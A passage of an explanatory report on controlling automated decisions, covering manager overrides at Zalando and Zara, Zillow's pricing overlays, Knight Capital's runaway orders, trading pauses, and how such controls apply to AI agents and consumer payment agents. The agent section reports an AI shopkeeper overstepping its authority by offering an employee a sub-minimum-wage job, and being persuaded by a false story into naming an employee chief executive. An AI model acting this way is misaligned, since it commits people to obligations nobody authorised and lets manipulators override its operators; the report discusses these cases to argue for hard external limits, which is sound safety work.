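| Overrides blocked | The half expected to perform worst | All |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Prices | +30% | +14% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear change |

The 237% gain is less dramatic than it sounds because it was probably measured against a small total. With the overrides in place, either the better or the worse half of these products made a profit, and the other half made a loss. The experiment was also short, and blocking a discount leaves more clothes unsold, which Zalando may have had to clear later at a lower price.

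In the second experiment, blocking the overrides with above-average predictions reduced profit. Blocking the others seemed to increase it, though that could have been chance. Zalando would therefore do better to filter its managers' overrides than to ban them or accept them all.

Huelden and colleagues think many overrides were bad because managers used the same discount everywhere, even though customers in different countries respond differently. The good overrides may have drawn on knowledge of fashion trends, and may also have bypassed the algorithm's safety rules, which limit how much a price can change from one week to the next. A manager who knows that a style has gone out of fashion has a good reason to cut its price faster than those rules allow.

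### Too little trust and too much

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than a person. Automation bias is a tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. A company that tries to reduce one can cause the other. For example, if it penalises planners for every override that turns out badly, they may stop correcting the algorithm's obvious errors.

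The fashion chain Zara had trouble getting managers to use its pricing software. The software recommended price cuts during clearance sales, and one manager for each country made the final decision. Zara expected managers to follow the recommendations because a 2008 pilot had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% and their incentive pay rose with revenue. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that in the winter 2010 sales, managers followed the recommendations 61% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% of the time in franchise countries.

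When managers departed from the software's advice, they usually set a lower price. They still seemed to follow an old rule of thumb of cutting the price of anything that would not sell out before the sale ended, whereas the software would leave some clothes unsold if that brought in more revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca see the managers' behavior as attachment to a familiar method, which is slightly different from losing faith in an algorithm after it makes a mistake.

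Zara then added a measure of revenue to the managers' screens, which made no clear difference. A year later it added each manager's figure from the previous year for comparison. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9 percentage points relative to managers in the other countries. All managers received the change at once, so something else affecting the franchises could have caused the rise. The study also didn't measure how much each override gained or lost.

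A heavier workload affected the two groups differently. For each extra price they had to set within a product group, managers in countries with Zara-owned stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the advice. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to do so, although the evidence for this is weaker. Busy people may give each price less thought and fall back on either habit or the software.

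### Letting people make small changes

One remedy for algorithm aversion is to let people change the algorithm's output a little. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested this by paying people to predict high school students' ranks on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants could use a statistical model but knew it was off by 17.5 points on average.

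In the first study, with 288 participants, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points. In a second study, with 816 participants, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. About 71% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 or 5 points, and 68% did when the limit was 2 points, compared with 47% when they couldn't adjust them at all.

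In a third study, participants completed a round of forecasts, saw how accurate they had been and then chose a method for another round. The table shows the average error in the second round.

| Method chosen | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Model with changes of up to 10 points | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

Participants chose their own methods, so the differences could partly reflect who chose which method. But the researchers randomly offered each participant either limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes did better.

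The small changes helped because they made people more willing to use the model, not because they noticeably improved its forecasts. The participants also had only the information the model already used. But a bakery manager who knows about a marathon may need to cut a forecast by half, which a 2% limit would not allow.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that limits on changes helped, while Fildes and colleagues found that large changes were the most useful. The findings may differ because the planners in the Fildes study probably made large changes when they had strong information about a promotion or a customer. A company could allow small changes freely and require a specific reason for a large one, such as "the street will be closed on Saturday".

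### When people and AI work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

When people outperformed the AI, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. But when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

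A study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss found both patterns using the same method:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer who couldn't do the job well is a poor choice to supervise software that does it well. Explaining the AI's reasoning or showing how confident it was made no significant difference on average, so companies shouldn't count on them to make up for a reviewer's lack of expertise.

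Despite these results, a company may have reason to keep people involved even when its AI is better on average. The better of the two is a demanding benchmark, because a company may not know in advance whether the person or the AI is better. Average accuracy also gives little weight to rare disasters. A reviewer who makes ordinary decisions slightly worse could be worth keeping if they prevent one order large enough to bankrupt the company.

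AI has also improved greatly since mid-2023, so there are probably more tasks now where giving a person the final say lowers average performance. Only new experiments can show which ones.

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those experiments, people and AI together did better on average than either alone, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance. A retailer could test this division of work by letting software forecast ordinary weeks while planners estimate the effect of promotions.

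### Approving an agent's actions

In these studies, people mostly changed or rejected a forecast, a price or a classification. With an AI agent, a company may instead ask someone to approve each action before the agent takes it. Andon Labs did this when its shopkeeping agent, Luna, recommended dismissing a worker. Approval can stop a bad action, but it doesn't protect against things the agent forgets to do, such as reordering milk.

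Approvers also need to see more than the action they are approving. The forgetful beer retailer from the supply-chain example ordered 12, 16, 20 and 24 cases in successive weeks as its stock ran down. Someone who saw only the falling stock and the latest order could reasonably have approved all four. By then the shop had 72 cases on order while selling eight a week, a total that would have looked alarming if the approval screen had shown it.

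Reviewing every decision can also cost more than it saves. Suppose an agent places 200 orders a day and two of them are bad. A tired reviewer catches one of the two and mistakenly blocks 5% of the good orders, or about 10. If a bad order costs $1,000 and a blocked good one costs $50, the review saves about $500 a day before the reviewer's wages. If a bad order costs only $400, the review loses about $100 a day before wages. Reviewing only the orders that are expensive or hard to reverse would be better, and would also give the reviewer more time for each.

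A company can measure automation bias by occasionally inserting a harmless test order that the approver should reject. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove bias, because the agent's orders may be good.

Adding a second reviewer creates another decision about whom to trust. In *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) designed two experiments in which a supervisor had to choose between an AI system's demand forecast and a planner's revision of it. A supervisor in that position needs to know how often similar revisions have helped. Without that record, they may simply side with a confident planner or with the software.

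### Zillow's overlays as one large override

If the investors' allegations are right, Zillow's overlays were a single policy that added money to thousands of offers, which is very different from a planner changing one forecast. The closest parallel is Zalando, where managers applied the same discount across countries. Other managers approved the discounts in batches of up to thousands of products, checking the overall level of discounts rather than individual prices.

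When one override applies to many decisions, its error is repeated in all of them. Suppose analysts separately adjust 1,000 offers on $400,000 houses, and their adjustments are typically wrong by 5% in random directions. These errors mostly cancel out, leaving the total off by about $630,000. If managers instead add a single overlay to all 1,000 offers and it is 5% too high, the total is off by $20 million. In practice the gap would be smaller, because sellers would accept more of the analysts' high offers than their low ones.

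A broad correction can still be sensible, because rising prices affect most houses and asking every analyst to estimate the same national trend would be inefficient. But an override that improves a forecast can be a bad decision. If the overlays moved Zillow's offers from about 6% below resale prices to about 2% above them, as its second-quarter results suggest, they brought the offers closer to resale prices but turned a profit into a loss.

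The overlays also gave the final say to people who knew little about each house. Zillow's pricing analysts examined individual houses but apparently couldn't change the overlays. At Zalando, specialists proposed changes, and the company could use an estimate of profit to identify the bad ones. Zillow could have done something similar by letting analysts reject an overlay when they had specific evidence about a house, then checking whether those rejections saved money.

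Whether an overlay improves a forecast depends on the information it is based on. If Zillow's managers raised offers because they expected prices to rise 5% by September, they could later check that forecast. A target of buying 5,000 homes a month is not evidence of what a house is worth. It might justify paying extra to grow, but managers should then record the extra as a cost of growth and decide how much they are willing to lose.

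The described overlays only raised offers, and Fildes and colleagues found that planners' upward changes were less reliable than their downward ones. Raising offers was also riskier for Zillow than lowering them, because an offer that is too low usually only loses the purchase, while one that is too high can leave the company with an overpriced house. Zillow could have let analysts lower offers freely and required stronger evidence to raise them. It would then have bought fewer homes, so managers with an ambitious purchase target might have resisted the change.

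The overlays were also large for a business with such thin margins. The average addition was almost four times the 2% that Zillow allowed itself to lose on a house. Zillow could have limited routine overlays to 2% and let managers ask to exceed the limit if they gave a reason and ran a smaller trial first.

Zillow could have tested the overlays by leaving them off one offer in ten, chosen at random. Within days, it would have known how many additional sellers the higher offers attracted. After some months, resale prices would have shown whether the additional houses were worth the extra money Zillow paid for every house it bought with an overlay.

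An overlay continues until somebody removes it, whereas an override of one offer ends when the owner accepts or refuses. Zillow's overlays may have outlasted Project Ketchup, the plan they supported, because nobody removed them. If each overlay had expired after 30 days, managers would have had to justify it again before Zillow completed its record third-quarter purchases.

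## Which automatic limits and feedback checks would have caught the losses sooner?

A cap on exposure would probably have prevented most of the loss at the stockbroker Knight Capital and much of the loss at Zillow. A maximum price would have stopped the runaway book price on Amazon within about two weeks. A check that would have prevented Cisco's losses is harder to name. The best evidence on such controls comes from stock trading, where regulators have investigated failures in detail and researchers have measured the effects of automatic limits.

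### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight's software sent millions of unwanted orders to US stock exchanges. When Knight stopped it about 45 minutes later, the company held roughly $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold roughly $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the loss to a faulty software installation. According to the settlement, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, the problem began with an old function called Power Peg. It split a customer's order into small ones and kept sending them until a counter showed that the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another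 part of the system, which left Power Peg unable to stop by itself, and did not retest the function.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and reused the on-off setting that had once activated it. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the missed server and started Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

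Knight's staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused Power Peg to start handling orders there too.

Knight's failure was in the action it took, not in a forecast, so a better forecast would not have helped. Knight had several chances to catch the failure.

### The warnings and limits Knight did not use

Starting at 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" to a group of Knight employees. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

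Once trading began, the unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it did not stop new orders. Senior staff saw the account growing, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares were coming from.

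A hard limit is a cap that an automated system cannot exceed. A tripwire pauses the system or calls in a person when a measurement crosses a threshold. Knight's $2 million limit relied on someone remembering the number and noticing that the account had passed it, so it was neither a hard limit nor a tripwire.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working $2 million limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately. A limit that low might also have interrupted normal trading, but Knight would have reached even a $200 million limit in about 80 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, the $200 million limit would have reduced Knight's loss from $460 million to about $14 million.

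Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have been better still. A broker should almost never buy more shares than its customers have ordered, so this check would rarely raise a false alarm. Another part of Knight's system had already detected that the 212 orders were filled, but did not pass this to the router.

Knight had one automatic price check, which kept orders within 9.5% of the market price. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, including these 212.

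An earlier accident had given Knight a reason to look for such gaps. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

### A rule that already required these limits

US law already required Knight to have automatic limits. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look like duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

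Knight reviewed its compliance and concluded that it complied with the rule. The review mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that, through a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

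SEC staff leave the level of the rule's thresholds to each broker's "reasonable business judgment", according to Mondaq. A broker could therefore set a limit so high that it would never interfere with trading, which would provide little protection.

### Price bands after the flash crash

Exchanges also use limits to protect the whole market from extreme prices. They adopted the current limits after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered. Investigators blamed one firm's large sale of futures, which set off further selling by high-speed trading programs (Los Angeles Times, *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds*, 2010).

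The firm set its algorithm to sell at a target rate of 9% of trading volume, according to the official report, as quoted by TraderPlanet. This created a feedback loop, because the algorithm sold faster whenever other traders passed contracts back and forth more quickly. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from prices moments earlier, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000.

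During the crash, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs that market, says the pause led to the recovery by giving buyers time to return. That is plausible, but CME was judging its own safeguard, and we can't tell from one recovery what would have happened without the pause.

From June 2010, exchanges began to pause trading in any stock whose price moved by more than 10% within five minutes. Price bands, which the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes, replaced this rule from 2013. For most of the day, shares in large companies can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, so a share averaging $25 must trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to buy reaches the top of the band, or the best offer to sell reaches the bottom, traders have 15 seconds to fill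 or cancel it. If they don't, trading stops for five minutes.

The 15-second wait filters out most false alarms. In 2025, prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times, but only 11% of these led to a pause. A business could likewise hold an unusual order briefly and call in a person only if the problem persists.

### Do automatic pauses work?

Pauses seem to make extreme prices rarer, but they have side effects. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* (Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, 2017) found that large, short-lived price swings were less common under the price bands than before the US had any limits on individual stocks. Whether the bands work better than the earlier 10% rule depends on how the two are compared.

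*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compared the price movements that triggered 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between 2010 and 2014 with similar movements from before pauses existed. Pauses tended to break price trends and helped traders settle on a new price. But prices were more volatile before a pause and for up to half an hour afterwards, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

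One possible reason is a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to act before a pause and so push the price towards the limit. The evidence for it is mixed. *Reconsidering Price Limit Effectiveness* found no such effect and concluded that price limits can reduce volatility. Global Trading reports that the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found no magnet effect before market-wide halts. The federation also found that traders were more reluctant to offer to buy and sell after those halts than after pauses in single stocks.

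Limits can also cause problems elsewhere. On 24 August 2015 exchanges halted trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. Other safeguards had delayed the opening of many stocks, which made it hard to value the funds that held them. These delays can't be the whole explanation, because a fund holding only Nasdaq stocks also swung widely although all its stocks opened on time. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the halts to a spike in trading and a shortage of traders willing to take the other side.

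A company can sometimes reduce false alarms without loosening a limit, by changing the baseline from which the limit is measured. Hughes's *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* examines a change to the starting price that exchanges use to calculate the day's first price band for stocks that do not trade in the opening auction. Trading pauses fell by more than 75% after the change. Similarly, a shop will get fewer false alarms if it compares December orders with last December's rather than with November's.

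Bands based on recent prices limit how fast a price can move, but not how far. A share that rose 1% every five minutes would stay inside a 5% band and double in just under six hours. Both Amazon booksellers would have needed an absolute maximum price, because each new price looked reasonable next to the other seller's.

### Checks for businesses that learn slowly

Knight could see its positions within seconds, but Zillow waited months to learn what a house was worth. A limit on realised losses would come too late for a business like Zillow's, which needs checks that produce evidence earlier or reduce the amount at stake while it waits.

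A company could start with a trial run in which the software makes decisions but nobody carries them out, then compare the software's offers or orders with what happened. This is cheap and catches gross errors, provided the company tests the system exactly as installed. Testing Knight's new code on one of the seven correctly updated servers would have missed the fault.

A trial run can't show how people will respond to real offers, so it misses adverse selection. Zillow's published comparisons also missed it because they covered only owners who had refused its offers.

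Once a system is making real decisions, a company can keep a randomised holdout, a small share of decisions that it leaves under the old rule. A fall in house prices would affect both groups, so the difference between their results shows the effect of the new rule. Leaving the overlays off a random tenth of Zillow's offers, as suggested earlier, would have been a holdout. A holdout fails if the two groups affect each other. If a chain tested higher bread stocks in one shop, that shop might draw customers from the chain's other shop down the road, so the chain would do better to randomise whole towns.

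Tracking forecast errors by purchase month can reveal losses that average profits hide. The company groups houses by the month it agreed to buy them and follows each group until every house has sold. Suppose it buys 100 houses in June that will earn $10,000 each and 1,000 in July that will lose $14,000 each. In September it sells 90 of the June houses and 30 of the July ones. Its average profit that month is $4,000 per house, which looks healthy. Grouping the sales by purchase month shows that the July houses are losing $14,000 each, with 970 still to sell.

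Early results from a cohort can still be too optimistic, because the best bargains tend to sell first. Asking prices help because they also cover listed houses that haven't sold, and bank analysts used them to spot Zillow's overpayments in October 2021. A former data scientist quoted in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* said Zillow also tracked how much houses gained in value between its offer and the completion of the purchase. Grouping those gains by the week of the offer might have shown price growth slowing well before the resales did.

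The same employee's team ran a dashboard, updated daily, that compared offers, acceptances and purchases with Zillow's targets. The complaint lists some of what the dashboard showed, and that partial list does not include the expected profit on each month's purchases. If managers see purchases every day but profits only every quarter, they will find it easier to respond to purchases.

Tripwires work best on figures that arrive quickly, such as the share of sellers who accept. Suppose half of sellers normally accept, and the company makes 100 offers a day. A tripwire set at 60% would go off by chance about once every two months. In the earlier example, the $12,000 overlay raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 79%, which would almost certainly set off the tripwire on the first day.

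### What a cap on unsold houses changes

Suppose a company buys 1,000 houses a month, overpays by $14,000 on each and gets its first resale results after four months. By then it has committed itself to losing 4 × 1,000 × $14,000 = $56 million, without seeing any evidence of a problem. The table compares this company with one that doubles its purchases every month, and shows the effect of a cap of 2,000 unsold houses.

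| Purchases | Cap on unsold houses | Houses bought before first results | Loss already committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a month | None | 4,000 | $56 million |
| 1,000 a month | 2,000 | 2,000 | $28 million |
| 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, then 8,000 a month | None | 15,000 | $210 million |
| 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, then 8,000 a month | 2,000 | 2,000 | $28 million |

The cap limits how many times the company can repeat a mistake before discovering it, which matters most when the company is growing. It doesn't detect the overpayment or improve any single purchase.

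A cap on unsold houses also slows buying automatically when sales are delayed. The number of unsold houses equals monthly purchases multiplied by the months each house takes to sell. With a cap of 2,000 and houses that take four months to sell, the company can buy an average of 500 a month. If a shortage of painters stretches that time to eight months, it can buy only 250. Zillow instead bought faster in 2021 as its renovation backlog grew.

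The cap has to count houses that the company has agreed to buy but does not yet own. When Zillow announced its closure, 8,200 of its 17,900 houses were still under contract, so a cap on only the houses it owned would have left out nearly half. If Zillow had capped the total at 6,000, its expected loss would have been about $184 million instead of $550 million, assuming the same average loss per house. But 6,000 is a figure chosen in hindsight, and Zillow's managers might reasonably have chosen a higher one.

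If the company's prices are right, the cap costs it money. At a profit of $8,000 per house, the 2,000 purchases it gave up in the first example would have earned $16 million. Its managers would have to decide whether halving the possible loss is worth losing that profit.

Another approach is to tie growth to completed results. Suppose Zillow could have doubled its monthly purchases only after houses bought at the current pace had resold at a profit, which takes about four months. Starting from 620 a month in early 2021, it could have doubled in April and again in August, and would have bought about 6,200 houses in the third quarter instead of 9,680. The rule would have slowed the growth but not stopped it, because houses bought in the spring were still making money.

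A stricter version of the rule would have required profits to stay within Zillow's target range. Zillow's profits in early 2021 were far above that range, so the rule would have held purchases at about 620 houses a month, or roughly 1,900 in the third quarter. The effect of such a rule therefore depends heavily on whether unexpected profit counts as a success or a warning.

### When a system shapes its own data

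All of these checks depend on records, which a system's own decisions can distort. Suppose a shop's customers want 80, 100 or 120 loaves a day, equally often. The shop's software sets each month's daily stock to the average daily sales it recorded the month before, and it starts at 100, the correct average demand. On days when customers want 120 loaves, it records only 100 sales because the shop has run out.

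| Month | Loaves stocked each day | Average sales recorded | Average unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 85.9 | 84.0 | 16.0 |

The stock keeps falling towards 80 loaves. At that level the shop sells out every day, wastes no bread and forecasts its sales perfectly, but leaves a fifth of demand unmet. The gap between forecast and recorded sales shrinks every month, so the system seems to be improving.

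The shop needs to record when each shelf runs empty and treat that day's sales as a minimum estimate of demand, because more sales data of the same kind won't fix the problem. It can also overstock on a few randomly chosen days to see how much customers would buy, though some bread will be left over.

Cisco's records had the opposite problem, because duplicate orders made demand look too high. At Knight, the faulty orders moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. A program that used those prices to check its trades would have relied partly on the effects of its own mistake.

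### The earliest signals

For four of the cases, the table lists the first sign of trouble that someone could have seen at the time. The date for the book is based on the assumption that its price began at $100 and both sellers followed the rules Eisen worked out.

| Case | Earliest visible signal | When it appeared | Check that would have used it | Cost in false alarms | Confidence that it would have helped |
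|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow | Profit per house about three times the top of its target range | February 2021, nine months before closure | Hold growth when results leave the range in either direction | High: months of lost growth in a rising market | Medium: the signal is clear, but managers could have widened the range |
| Cisco | Long waits, which gave customers a reason to order twice | 2000, months before the $2.25 billion charge | Deposits, or cancellation fees on large orders | Medium: some genuine customers would have gone elsewhere | Low: nobody knows how many orders were duplicates, and real demand also collapsed |
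| Amazon book | A used textbook priced above $1,000 | About day 10, six weeks before the peak | A maximum price | Very low: only rare books would need an exception | High |
| Knight | Emails reporting a "Power Peg" error | 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened | An alert that someone must investigate before trading starts | Unknown: staff did not usually read these emails | Medium for the emails, high for a working position limit |

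Knight could have found the mistake even sooner if a second technician had compared the eight servers after the installation. The SEC says such a check "could have identified that a server had been missed". Nothing drew attention to the eighth server at that stage, so the check would have had to be routine.

### Hindsight and Zillow's guardrail

These signals look obvious partly because the table contains only failures. Plenty of companies have had long waiting lists or unexpectedly high profits without later losing hundreds of millions of dollars.

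Suppose a disaster begins in 1 of every 100 quarters, and a tripwire goes off in 90% of those quarters and 10% of ordinary ones. Over 1,000 quarters, it gives 9 correct warnings and 99 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. By the umbrella rule from the first section, that is still enough to justify a $5 million pause that would prevent a $300 million loss, because the chance of disaster only has to be above 1.7%. If the pause costs $30 million, the chance has to be above 10%, so the company should ignore this alarm or find a better one.

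A company can estimate these rates by replaying a proposed tripwire on its past data, including the years when nothing went wrong. It should choose the threshold before looking at the results, because afterward it can always find one that would have caught the last large loss.

Zillow did set a threshold in advance: it aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breakeven, a range its finance chief, Allen Parker, called a "guardrail". The first breach in the run-up to the closure was an unexpectedly high profit, announced in February 2021. The complaint quotes analysts who welcomed it. Deutsche Bank raised its valuation of the home-buying business, and the brokerage BTIG called the quarter "a real proof point".

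Zillow's managers recognized that the profit did not come from skill alone. In May, Parker said that the strong housing market had contributed to the results, but only temporarily. He also said that sharper pricing had reduced the return by about 120 basis points since the previous quarter. Raising offers made sense if the goal was to get back inside the range.

But the breach was also evidence that Zillow's forecasts were less accurate than its thin margins required. A guardrail that only prompted managers to raise or lower their offers did not address that problem.

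Zillow could have decided beforehand how it would respond to a breach in each direction. After unexpected profit, for example, it could have tried higher offers in a few cities and raised them elsewhere only once the first of those houses had resold. The trial would have taken about four months, and Opendoor would probably have extended its lead in the meantime.

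## Which of these lessons carry over to AI agents, and which do not?

The lessons about money carry over best. A cap on exposure limits losses whatever the software does, so it should work on an AI agent for the same reason it would have worked at Knight Capital. Lessons that depend on predicting what the software will do carry over less well. An agent can lose money in more ways than a fixed rule can, may respond differently to the same situation, and may give in to a persuasive customer. But it can also notice trouble that no programmer thought to check for.

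### Six differences between a forecast and an agent

| | Forecast with a fixed rule | AI agent | Control that matters more | Control that gets weaker or unworkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Makes an offer, places an order or sets a price | Also writes emails, makes promises and changes records | Restricting its tools and accounts | Testing every possible action (unworkable) |
| Consistency | Same input, same action | Identical runs can differ | Hard limits outside the agent | A few test runs before launch (weaker) |
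| Persuasion | Ignores arguments | May believe a false story | Checks in ordinary code | Written instructions (weaker) |
| Noticing trouble | Continues unless someone programmed a check | Can question an absurd order | Tripwires that call in a person | None, but its explanations need checking |
| Speed | Up to thousands of actions a second | Usually slower, but many agents can work at once | Caps on total exposure | Approving every action (unworkable at high volume) |
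| Shared models | Companies often tune their own | Many companies rent the same few | Limits across a whole market | A second opinion from a similar model (weaker) |

A price cap limits most of the damage a house-buying algorithm can do with one offer, but an agent can commit a company to spending money without making a payment. Anthropic gave Claudius, the agent in its office shop, no way to pay for anything, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. But when an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered that employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed off after a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ people. A limit on exposure therefore has to cover an agent's promises as well as its payments, just as a limit at Zillow would have had to count houses under contract.

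The variation between runs makes testing harder. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, report that two older models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a DeepSeek reasoning model, violated basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases. Newer models did better, but rare mistakes are hard to find by testing. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of passing 30 test runs without a problem. A company would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the disaster even once. A hard limit doesn't require the company to find the mistake first. Long and colleagues write that their spending cap did not make the agents better at ordering, but it stopped the most expensive orders when the agents' reasoning failed.

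A control that exists only as an instruction is weaker because people can persuade the agent not to follow it. During a vote on a name for the shop's chief executive agent, an Anthropic employee told Claudius that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it without evidence. When someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir, an employee, was now the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to take back control. Anthropic had added no special defences against manipulation, so a better-protected agent might have resisted. But a company can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by keeping the list of people who may approve spending where the agent cannot edit it.

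Some older controls become more useful with agents, because agents can notice problems. An agent could have read all the error emails that Knight's staff generally left unread, and asked whether to delay trading. It might have missed the important message among thousands of harmless ones, and Knight's past emails would have been a good way to test for this. An agent can also explain an unusual order to the person reviewing it, but the reviewer still needs the underlying figures because the explanation could be wrong.

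Knight's faulty software averaged almost 1,500 trades a second. An agent that thinks for several seconds before each order is much slower, so a tripwire has more time to work. But the agent can still place far more orders than a person could review, and acting quickly doesn't make the results arrive sooner. An agent that agrees to buy 50 houses in an afternoon still has to wait months to learn what they will sell for.

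### How consumer agents pay for things

People can now give AI agents access to their money. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI announced a rival, Dots, three weeks later. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents". Users connect their accounts, set goals and decide what a dot may do without asking, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Dots are also on by default for companies with a ChatGPT Enterprise plan, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

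Both agents ask the user before buying anything. Dots makes purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that the wallet requires a security check for every purchase. The user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the card network issues a substitute card number only after that approval, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one. OpenAI introduced the wallet on 13 November for its most expensive personal plan. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended it to US subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December.

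Muse pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe. The user approves the total in the chat. At shops that don't accept Link, Stripe gives Muse a card number that works once and only for the approved purchase. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that a separate agent called Sentinel must also approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

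| | Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | Muse with Link |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | Merchant, items, total and card, for each purchase | Total, for each purchase |
| What limits the payment | No substitute card number until the user approves | At shops without Link, a single-use number for that purchase |
| What the user can reverse | Whatever the merchant's return policy and the card's dispute rules allow | Also, on eligible purchases, free returns and cover for lost or damaged goods |

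These approvals should stop an agent from secretly buying 95 board games. They are less good at stopping a bad deal, because a screen that shows the items and the total doesn't show the cheaper seller that the agent missed. Approving purchases one at a time also doesn't limit total spending. And people may stop reading the requests. According to Techlicious, Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts, and the company warned of "approval fatigue", though most of those prompts may have deserved approval.

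Returning a sweater is easy, but many of an agent's other actions are harder to undo. xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the guide to a competing agent, warns that an approval "does not reverse work already completed". A dot can't take back an email it has sent to a supplier, for example. A purchase can also fail after the user approves it, so OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), a page of release notes, tells users to check the merchant's confirmation. An agent that wrongly assumed the order had failed might buy the same thing twice, much as Nike's old and new systems did.

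Merchants can also refuse agents. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops them from buying on its site. It also reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Those hard limits would replace the user's attention as the main protection.

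### Setting the limits in advance

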